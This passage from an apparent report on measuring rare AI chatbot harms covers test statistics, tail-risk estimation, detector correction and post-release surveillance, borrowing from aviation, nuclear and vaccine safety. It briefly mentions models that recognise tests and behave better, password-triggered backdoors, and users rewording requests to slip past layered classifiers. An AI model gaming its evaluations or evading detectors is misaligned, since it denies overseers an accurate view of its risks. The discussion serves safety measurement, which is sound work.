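The first prior goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century and happens to reproduce the rule of three. It is less neutral than it may look, because it assigns a 99 percent probability to the model giving harmful answers in more than 1 percent of conversations, which nobody believes about a modern chatbot. The third prior has the opposite problem. If harm is impossible, a clean test is certain, while at most other harm rates it is unlikely, so 10,000 clean conversations raise the probability of perfect safety from 50 percent to 99.99 percent. With a few dozen failures among the 10,000 conversations, all three priors would give nearly the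 same answer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, assumptions added only to complete the prior can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago, when computers took over the controls of aircraft. Some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this requirement prompted them to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued in the earlier paper that often no one can demonstrate that software meets such a requirement, even if it does.

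By the rule of three, it takes three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years, to show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one per billion hours. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and a system then runs for a year without failing, we should give it only an even chance of getting through another year.

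Testing the parts of a redundant system separately can't establish how rarely they all fail together. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Tests can establish each program's failure rate, but not that the failures are independent. Programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult, so the programs may share faults, and joint failures are too rare to measure directly. The same problem applies to a chatbot protected by several layers of classifiers. Multiplying their miss rates gives a very small number, but it may be too low because a disguised request that gets past one classifier may well get past the next.

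Safety standards have not entirely resolved how to test for very rare failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, even though it accepts that this testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What the driverless-car record can and can't show

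The target for driverless cars is more modest because regulators can compare them with human drivers. When Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND studied the problem in 2016, about 1.09 Americans died in traffic per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

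Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has covered roughly that distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its latest safety analysis reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The first figure is based on plenty of data. It amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers.

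An independent study supports this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by a research institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction is 68 percent. Austin was the only one of the four cities studied where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, by 4 percent, but Waymo drove too few miles there for the difference to mean much.

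Serious crashes are harder to judge because there are fewer of them. When Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so even if Waymo were no safer than a human driver, it would have a 30 percent chance of having none. At the same benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 60 serious crashes over the full 271 million miles, and a 95 percent reduction leaves three. The exact interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent. Across all cities, the improvement in serious crashes is therefore well established, but its size is less certain than it looks from the 95 percent figure alone.

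The record is still too small to judge deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a perfect record would only just show that Waymo is no worse. To show the same 95 percent reduction in deaths as in serious crashes, the cars would have to drive 5.5 billion miles without a death. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes country roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Driving more miles on those roads would not show how the cars behave elsewhere.

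Chatbots accumulate experience much faster than self-driving cars, but they can't be compared with a human baseline the way self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers. Nobody has a record of how often people give each other dangerous advice on pathogens, so even if we measured a chatbot's rate well, we still wouldn't know whether it was acceptable.

### Asking for only part of a prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor use a partial prior instead of going without one or inventing a complete one. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 percent confident that a car's fatality rate is below a tenth of the human rate. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement. The assessor then reports the lowest confidence in the system that any of them gives after the test results.

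With no failures in the data, it is easy to see which prior this is. Call the rate that the assessor wants to demonstrate p, the lower rate in their statement ε, and their confidence in it θ. A clean record supports low rates most strongly, so the worst case gives the good possibilities as little support as it can, by putting all of the θ exactly at ε. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the system is barely unacceptable and has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After n clean tests, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

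θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For deaths per mile, with p at the human rate and ε at a tenth of it, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence depends strongly on θ:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is below a tenth of the human rate | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 520 million |

An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence needs about a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, while one who starts with an even chance needs slightly more than 275 million. This is why *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says the method could make the necessary testing feasible for a car that people are already fairly confident in.

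*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to cars that have failures on their record. The assessor then also has to state the lowest failure rate they consider possible. Otherwise the worst-case prior could put all the favourable probability on a rate of practically zero, which a single failure would rule out.

The difficulty is justifying the 90 percent. Engineers can point to inspections of the design or to the record of a similar system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys work that carries confidence over from an earlier version of the software, if the assessor has grounds to believe that the update did not make it worse. This condition is hard to meet for language models, because a new model often has abilities that its predecessor lacked. Tests of ordinary size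 won't make up for weak grounds. For example, an assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that harmful answers are rarer than 1 in 10 million would, after 10,000 clean conversations, be 90.08 percent sure that they are rarer than 1 in a million.

The method considers the worst case only for what the assessor has not already assumed. If the assessor wrongly assumes that the tests are independent or representative, the result can still be too optimistic.

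### Estimating rates that the sample is too small to show

So far, each test has counted only as a pass or a failure. But language models usually generate words partly at random, so a researcher can also estimate how likely a harmful answer was, even when the model gave a harmless one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a model can refuse a harmful request when tested once and still have a small probability of complying with it. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74 percent when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness.

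In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small probabilities of harm measured in testing to predict what will happen at a larger scale. They measure the probability that the model does the harmful thing in response to each test prompt, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. For a broad class of distributions, this growth follows a simple pattern described by *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records.

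In the version that Jones and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant fraction. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000, so the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about one time in 60. In practice, they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns the pattern into a straight line, and fit the line to the ten highest scores.

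They tested this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A company could use such a forecast as a warning that trouble is likely at scale, but I would not base a threshold on one.

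Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They were right in 75 percent of cases. None of their forecasts went beyond 500,000 queries, which a popular chatbot handles in minutes. They expect the straight line to continue to much larger scales, but nobody can check this before release.

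*Importance sampling* estimates the rate of a rare harm by drawing test cases from a distribution in which the harm is common, then weighting each case to correct for the bias. A case that is 100,000 times more likely in the biased sample than in reality counts as 1/100,000 of a case. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 biased samples are harmful and each has this weight. The estimated real rate is then 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or 1 in a million. Ordinary testing would need several million samples to do as well.

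Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on models small enough that they could measure the true probabilities. They fed eight kinds of random text to transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would predict a particular rare word fragment next. They ran more than four billion samples to find the true probabilities, and chose fragments with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

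Two kinds of importance sampling, which looks for inputs that push the model towards the rare output, did best. A third method, *activation extrapolation*, splits the model's internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, so that 65,000 real samples yield more than four billion artificial ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the harm, whereas importance sampling fails when nobody can find one. That could happen with a model that misbehaves only in response to a secret password.

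Parulekar and Liu (2026) found support for this concern when they repeated the experiment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Activation extrapolation never did, but it tended to overestimate. They propose a third approach, *splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if there are six steps to a harmful output and one in ten of the samples that reach each step gets past it, the overall probability is 1 in a million, but no single step requires a huge sample. Splitting had the smallest average bias. Yet when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation often scored best because its errors were mostly overestimates. The best estimator, like the best alert threshold, therefore depends on how bad each kind of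 mistake is relative to the other.

These experiments are far removed from real chatbot use, because the models were tiny, the inputs were random strings and the outputs were single word fragments. Angell and colleagues come closer to practice. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less inclined to refuse, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results to fit the original. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a form of splitting that needs no such access, and applies it to 12 models, including two frontier models. It measures excessive use of computing resources, which is much easier to score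 than harmfulness.

Scoring errors limit all of these methods. Angell and colleagues use another language model to judge which answers are harmful. If that model wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, the estimate will never fall much below 1 in 10,000, even with better sampling.

### When the tests don't resemble real use

All of these calculations assume that the test prompts come from the same population as real ones. Invented prompts rarely meet this assumption, and small differences in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of complying was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28 percent in the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide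 to the risk of another. Angell and colleagues do find that extreme value theory predicts the risk of unseen prompts well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the test half also had versions in the half used for the forecast, which made the test easier than one with entirely new requests.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on real conversations. The method takes past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. In a study of GPT-5.4, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Using real conversations avoids much of the problem of unrealistic prompts. But the method is still limited by the rule of three,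 and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that it loses resolution for very rare events. It also can't include conversations that people will start only because the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

Trials may also not be independent. Suppose the 10,000 clean conversations are 100 requests, each in 100 rewordings. If all rewordings of a request always succeeded or failed together, the company would in effect have run only 100 tests, and the bound would be 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between rewordings of the same request, a standard correction from survey statistics gives the equivalent of about 900 independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include doubts about independence in conservative Bayesian inference. In their model, the chance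 of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how confident they are that the runs are related in this way.

Published results often don't include enough detail for a reader to make any correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines cases in which developers reported no or almost no dangerous successes. OpenAI counted repeated runs at a single task. Anthropic counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges with 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty. None of these counts is a number of independent trials, which the rule of three requires. Sometimes the developer gives only "0%". If that means none out of 20, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent, while none out of 20,000 would limit it to 0.015 percent.

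The weakest assumption is that users behave like random draws. Someone who wants a harmful answer will reword the request until it works. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then post the wording online for others to copy. The harm rate could rise a thousandfold overnight without any change to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the kind of prompts changes or when attackers adapt.

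Companies can test for a harm that has rarely or never occurred by hiring people to attack the model, but the number of attempts then no longer measures the strength of the evidence. Kaur points out that the strength depends on how differently the attack would turn out against a safe and an unsafe model. If a team of attackers would break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all without harm, to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. However, the attack calculation requires knowing the 90 and 10 percent figures, and for a new kind of attack there are no models already known to be safe or unsafe on which to measure them.

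A model can also undermine the tests by recognising them and behaving better than it otherwise would. Its harmless answers then all result from recognising the test, so another 10,000 tests of the same kind would add almost no evidence about how it behaves in deployment.

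## How can the base rate be estimated once the system is in use?

Once a chatbot is in use, its operator can study real conversations instead of guessing what people will type. The number of alerts from a detector is a poor measure of the base rate of a rare harm, because most of the alerts are false alarms. The imaginary detector from the discussion of costs has its threshold set for a base rate of 1 in a million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would flag about 2.1 million harmless conversations and 83 of the 100 harmful ones. If the number of harmful conversations tripled, there would be 166 more alerts a day, but the daily total typically varies by more than a thousand through chance alone.

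Reviewers can discard the false alarms, but the confirmed alerts still leave out everything the detector missed. If users learned to disguise their requests, confirmed alerts would fall without any drop in harm. User reports also miss some harm. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content. They found that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, and note that some people don't report content they went looking for. Similarly, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon won't report the chatbot for giving it.

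### Correcting the alert count

If the operator knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of conversations flagged. Flags come from harmful conversations that the detector catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

Writing specificity for one minus the false positive rate and solving for the base rate gives

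base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978. In the first table of this report, the flag rate was 10.8 percent, and recall and specificity were both 90 percent. The formula gives 0.008 / 0.8, or 1 percent, which is the true base rate.

But the operator has to measure the error rates, and small mistakes in them can greatly change the estimated base rate. If the operator measured the 10 percent false positive rate on 1,000 harmless conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 12 percent, which would put the corrected base rate between 3 percent and minus 1.5 percent.

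The correction is useless when the harm is rarer than the error in the false positive rate. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of harmless conversations and 75 percent of harmful ones, and the true base rate is 1 in a million. The harmful conversations raise the flag rate from 1 percent to 1.00007 percent. Even a test on 100,000 harmless conversations leaves a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points in the false positive rate, over 800 times the difference the operator is looking for. The estimate could be anywhere from below zero to about 1 in 1,200. The operator would need about 70 billion harmless conversations, nearly two years of traffic, to shrink the margin of error to the size of the base rate, and somebody would have to confirm that none was harmful.

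A larger sample won't help if the test conversations differ from live ones, and that difference can easily double the false positive rate. An operator that assumed a false positive rate of 1 percent when the live rate was 2 percent would conclude that one conversation in 74 was harmful, even if none were.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected estimate to zero when the flag rate falls below the estimated false positive rate. That is reasonable for its purpose of measuring how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, but a safety team could mistake the zero for evidence that the harm doesn't occur.

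Low recall also makes the base rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that catches only about 20 percent of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. If such a checker reports a defect in one case out of ten, the true share of defective cases is very roughly 29 to 56 percent. The checker reported no defects in one set of cases, and no correction can recover a rate from zero reports.

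The formula works well enough for more common harms. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply it once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, because below that the bias is small enough to ignore.

### Reading conversations that the detector did not flag

To estimate how many harmful conversations the detector misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. If they pick out suspicious ones instead, they can't scale the result up to all traffic.

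The precision of the estimate depends on how many harmful conversations the sample contains. About 15 are enough for a margin of error of plus or minus 50 percent. The next table shows how much review that takes if the operator samples all traffic equally and a reviewer reads 50,000 conversations a year.

| Base rate | Conversations to read | Years of one reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.3 |
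| 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 15 million | 300 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.5 billion | 30,000 |

Reviewers can save labour by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. If the imaginary detector flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, it misses a quarter of the harmful ones. The 9 percent of traffic with the next-highest scores contains 83 percent of those misses, so reviewers find harmful conversations there nine times as often as in unflagged traffic as a whole. The operator has to correct for the uneven sampling. If it reads 1 in 100 conversations near the threshold and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, each harmful conversation it finds counts as 100 in the first group and 10,000 in the second.

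Pinterest does this with a continuous weight instead of two groups, and Dobi and colleagues report that its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In their simulation, moderate weighting by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent, but very strong weighting made it almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a single low-scoring violation then counted as a huge number of violations. Low-scoring requests still need to be sampled, because a new way of disguising a request will often score low if the detector was not trained on anything like it.

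Language models can do most of the reading. Pinterest uses one to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. For a harm with a base rate of 1 in a million, a model that wrongly marks 0.1 percent of harmless conversations would produce a thousand false positives for every harmful conversation. Staff could check every conversation the model marks. For a sample of 15 million, they would have to read about 15,000 conversations, which would take one person about four months. These checks would not find the harmful conversations the model misses. The operator can estimate how many there are by planting known examples in the sample, but harmful conversations disguised well enough to evade the detector may also evade the labelling model.

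Audits of private conversations are more intrusive than audits of public images. Pinterest uses the labels from its audits only to measure prevalence, never to act against a user. The same rule would suit a chatbot operator, with an exception for emergencies.

### What happened with RotaShield

Drug regulators have long had to look for harms too rare to show up in trials. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Researchers had by then run 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, as did one of the 4,633 who received a placebo. If the vaccines did not cause intussusception, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 39 percent of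 the time.

Only about 7,000 infants in the trials had received RotaShield itself. CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra obstructions per 10,000 infants, so the trials should have produced about one extra case. Nobody could have distinguished that case from the obstructions that affect 1 in 2,000 to 3,000 infants regardless of vaccination.

Over the next ten months, doctors and others reported 15 cases to a national database of suspected side effects. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, compares the 11 that began within a week of a dose, among infants vaccinated before June, with the 14 to 16 expected by chance. The count looked normal, but doctors report only some of the cases they see, and CDC then turned to more complete hospital records. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years at a Californian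 health insurer and 292 in Minnesota, compared with a usual rate of about 50. These figures came from only a few sick infants, and the Californian data were consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk than normal to a fiftyfold increase.

CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine anyway. More data were due within months, and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. Larger studies then found that the risk of obstruction was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that more than 500,000 infants had received it by then, which implies 50 to 100 extra obstructions. An AI company could likewise pause a new feature on inconclusive evidence when pausing would do little harm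 and more conclusive data are expected soon.

Databases of voluntary reports don't show how many people took a product, so they lack the denominator needed to calculate a base rate. Analysts therefore use *disproportionality rules*, which compare the share of reports about one product that mention a particular problem with the share for all other products. If bowel obstructions made up 5 percent of reports about one vaccine and 0.5 percent of reports about the others, the ratio would be ten, and analysts would investigate. A company could treat complaints about a new model in the same way. However, the ratio can rise because of a news story, and it can't replace the base rate in the cost rule.

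### Checking every week without raising false alarms

After RotaShield, American officials wanted to find such problems sooner, so since 2005 CDC has monitored new vaccines in the linked records of several health insurers, often every week. But frequent checks make false alarms more likely. An ordinary test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, repeated every week on all the data collected so far, has about a one in three chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year.

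The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this. After every case, the investigator divides the probability of all the data so far under a worryingly high rate by their probability under the normal rate. The investigator sets two limits for this ratio in advance. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real increase, the investigator raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, and concludes that the rate is normal when the ratio falls to 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21.

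Suppose an operator audits random conversations, expects 1 in 10,000 to be harmful, and wants to know if the rate has doubled. Each harmful conversation doubles the likelihood ratio, and every 10,000 harmless ones multiply it by 0.37. Seven harmful conversations in the first 20,000, where the operator expected two, would bring the ratio to 17 and trigger an alarm. If the audit found no harmful conversations, the operator could conclude after about 15,600 that the rate had not doubled.

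The result depends on which higher rate the investigator chooses. Davis describes a vaccine for which two choices gave opposite results. If the true risk is 20 percent above normal, a test for a 20 percent increase will tend to find one, while a test for a doubling will tend to find no increase, because the data fit a normal risk better than a doubled one. Martin Kulldorff therefore developed *maxSPRT*, which uses whichever higher rate fits the data best. In the audit example, that rate is 3.5 times normal, and the data are 43 times as probable under it as under the normal rate. Choosing the best fit after seeing the data makes this ratio larger, so the limit must be higher. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, investigators calculate the limit before surveillance begins, from the number of checks they plan and the overall false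 alarm rate they will accept.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of maxSPRT on the records of about eight million people. MaxSPRT found the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs without such risks, but it controls only for chance. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by employees of the drug company Pfizer, mentions an early signal that the shingles vaccine Shingrix increased the rate of a nerve disorder fivefold, but the increase did not last.

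Changes in record-keeping can also mislead. When Davis and his colleagues tried out the weekly system on old data, a whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement, probably because the health insurers had become better at recording seizures over the years. Similarly, a company that improves its detector after a launch could blame the new model for harm that had been occurring undetected before the launch. Sequential tests also assume that data already tested stay the same, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. An operator that changes its definition of harm and relabels old conversations has to restart the test.

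### Estimating accidents from near misses

Some harms are too rare to estimate even with surveillance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the risk of serious damage to a reactor core from *precursors*, events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator fails 1 time in 100, and operators then fail to restore power soon enough 1 time in 10, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. Analysts add up these probabilities for all precursors and divide the total by the years of reactor operation. Five such events in 1,000 reactor-years would give an estimate of 5 in a million per reactor-year.

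According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, analysts for the first study reviewed about 19,400 reports, identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. In 1980 and 1981 there were about as many precursors per year, but they were less dangerous, and the estimate fell by a factor of 14.

The number of near misses is a poor measure of risk because a few of them can make up most of it. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 near misses, or "precursors", at American nuclear plants in ten years, each with at least a 1 in a million chance of leading to core damage. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk.

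The method assumes that only chance separates near misses from accidents. It also requires a good model of what would have happened next and complete reporting. American nuclear plants must report safety failures by law, and resident inspectors would notice if they did not. Even so, Sattison advises against using the NRC's reports to infer trends in overall risk, because the selection rules and models changed so often.

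Precursor analysis could work for some AI accidents. If a coding agent tries to delete a customer's database but lacks permission, the company can find out how many other agents have permission and how often backups fail. The method is much less suited to deliberate misuse. An attacker who fails will try again in a different way, so success doesn't depend on chance alone. For a biological attack, the analyst would also have no past record for estimating the chance of completing the remaining steps.

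### Revising the threshold

An operator should decide before release what evidence would change its threshold, because afterwards it will be tempted to interpret the data in whichever way is convenient. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the trial of RotaTeq, a successor to RotaShield, set its rules in advance. The plan was to enrol at least 60,000 infants and, if the results were unclear, to add groups of 10,000 up to a total of 100,000. A monitoring board could stop the trial at any time if significantly more vaccinated infants than placebo recipients developed bowel obstructions. The vaccine would pass only if, in addition, the upper confidence bound on its risk was no more than ten times the placebo risk. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94 percent of the time, and the rules stopped one as dangerous as RotaShield 85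 to 91 percent of the time.

The rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq passed its trial, but with about 35,000 vaccinated infants, the trial was too small to detect the risk that later studies found. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that studies in several countries have since found about 1 to 6 extra bowel obstructions per 100,000 infants given RotaTeq or a similar vaccine. Passing a trial is therefore no reason to end surveillance.

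A chatbot operator could start with the minimax regret threshold for base rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. It would first release the new model to a small, randomly chosen group of users and keep the others on the old model for comparison. Reviewers would audit random conversations from both groups without knowing which model produced them. A release to 1 percent of users yields only 1 percent of the evidence that a full release would, so each stage should end after a set number of audited conversations rather than a set number of weeks.

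The stopping rule would be a sequential test with limits fixed in advance. If the test signals an increase in harm, the operator immediately stops expanding the release and lowers the alert threshold, then investigates. The operator can reverse both changes if the signal turns out to be false.

The operator should raise the threshold only when an audit supports it, because a year without reported harm may mean that harm is rare, that nobody noticed it, or that the safeguard prevented it. The audit should therefore count harmful attempts, including those the system blocked. By the rule of three, the operator must audit 300,000 random conversations without finding a harmful one before it can lower its upper limit on the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful examples planted to test them, it needs 600,000. Unaudited conversations don't count.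 When the model changes substantially, the 1 in 10,000 limit applies again until a new audit supports the lower one.

With the lower limit, the minimax regret threshold would flag 5 percent of harmless conversations instead of 16 percent, and 91 percent of harmful ones instead of 98 percent. If the true base rate is 1 in a million, the change would save about $5 million per million conversations. The audit would cost $15 million at $50 per conversation, and the savings would cover that within three million conversations. For a harm whose plausible base rate is below 1 in a billion, no audit of this kind could justify a higher threshold.

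## Where did aviation, nuclear power and other industries get their numbers?

Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits for accidents too rare for any audit to count. Each kind of catastrophic failure in an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and core damage at an American nuclear plant should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Regulators chose both figures by combining rough statistics with judgements about what the public would accept, not by counting such accidents.

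### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit goes back to Concorde. As FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts, the British aviation authority reckoned in the 1960s that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. It estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10 percent of them, so it wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every dangerous fault proved impractical. The authority instead assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure, and gave each an equal share of the total:

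1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The FAA, the American regulator, adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it. Nobody arrived at the 100 by counting failures. If an aircraft had 300 possible failures of this kind, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause a severe accident every 3.3 million hours instead of every 10 million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to extend the figure to a kind of aircraft nobody had in mind in the 1960s, electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities.

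The FAA does not treat one in a billion as a target accident rate, and meeting that limit is not enough to get an aircraft approved. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below the limit is not enough to show that the design is acceptable.

### From 0.1 percent to core damage

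The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, based its limits on the risks that a plant's neighbours already faced. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the agency to say how safe a plant should be. Under the goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death for the average person living within a mile of a plant. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths within ten miles. If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the limit for sudden deaths is 5 in 10 million. The NRC considered this low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry. It could set this limit without a record of nuclear accidents because it compared the risk with that of car crashes, falls and other everyday dangers.

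Checking a plant against the limit is much harder, since it requires predicting how far radiation would spread and how many people it would kill. Regulators therefore wanted a second limit on something easier to estimate. They chose the chance of damage to the reactor core, which was to be no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An industry group had proposed the same figure in 1981 because, with as many reactors as it expected, an accident like Three Mile Island would then happen only once in several decades. The NRC left the figure out of its 1986 policy but endorsed it as a benchmark in 1990.

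NRC staff paired the core damage limit with a 1 in 10 limit on the chance that the containment building fails after core damage. Together, the two limits allow one large release of radiation per 100,000 reactor-years. Using the accident figures above, a plant at both limits would meet the 0.1 percent goal if a release had less than a 1 in 20 chance of killing the average neighbour. The core damage limit is therefore compatible with the 0.1 percent goal, but it can't be derived from that goal alone.

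### Fault trees and event trees

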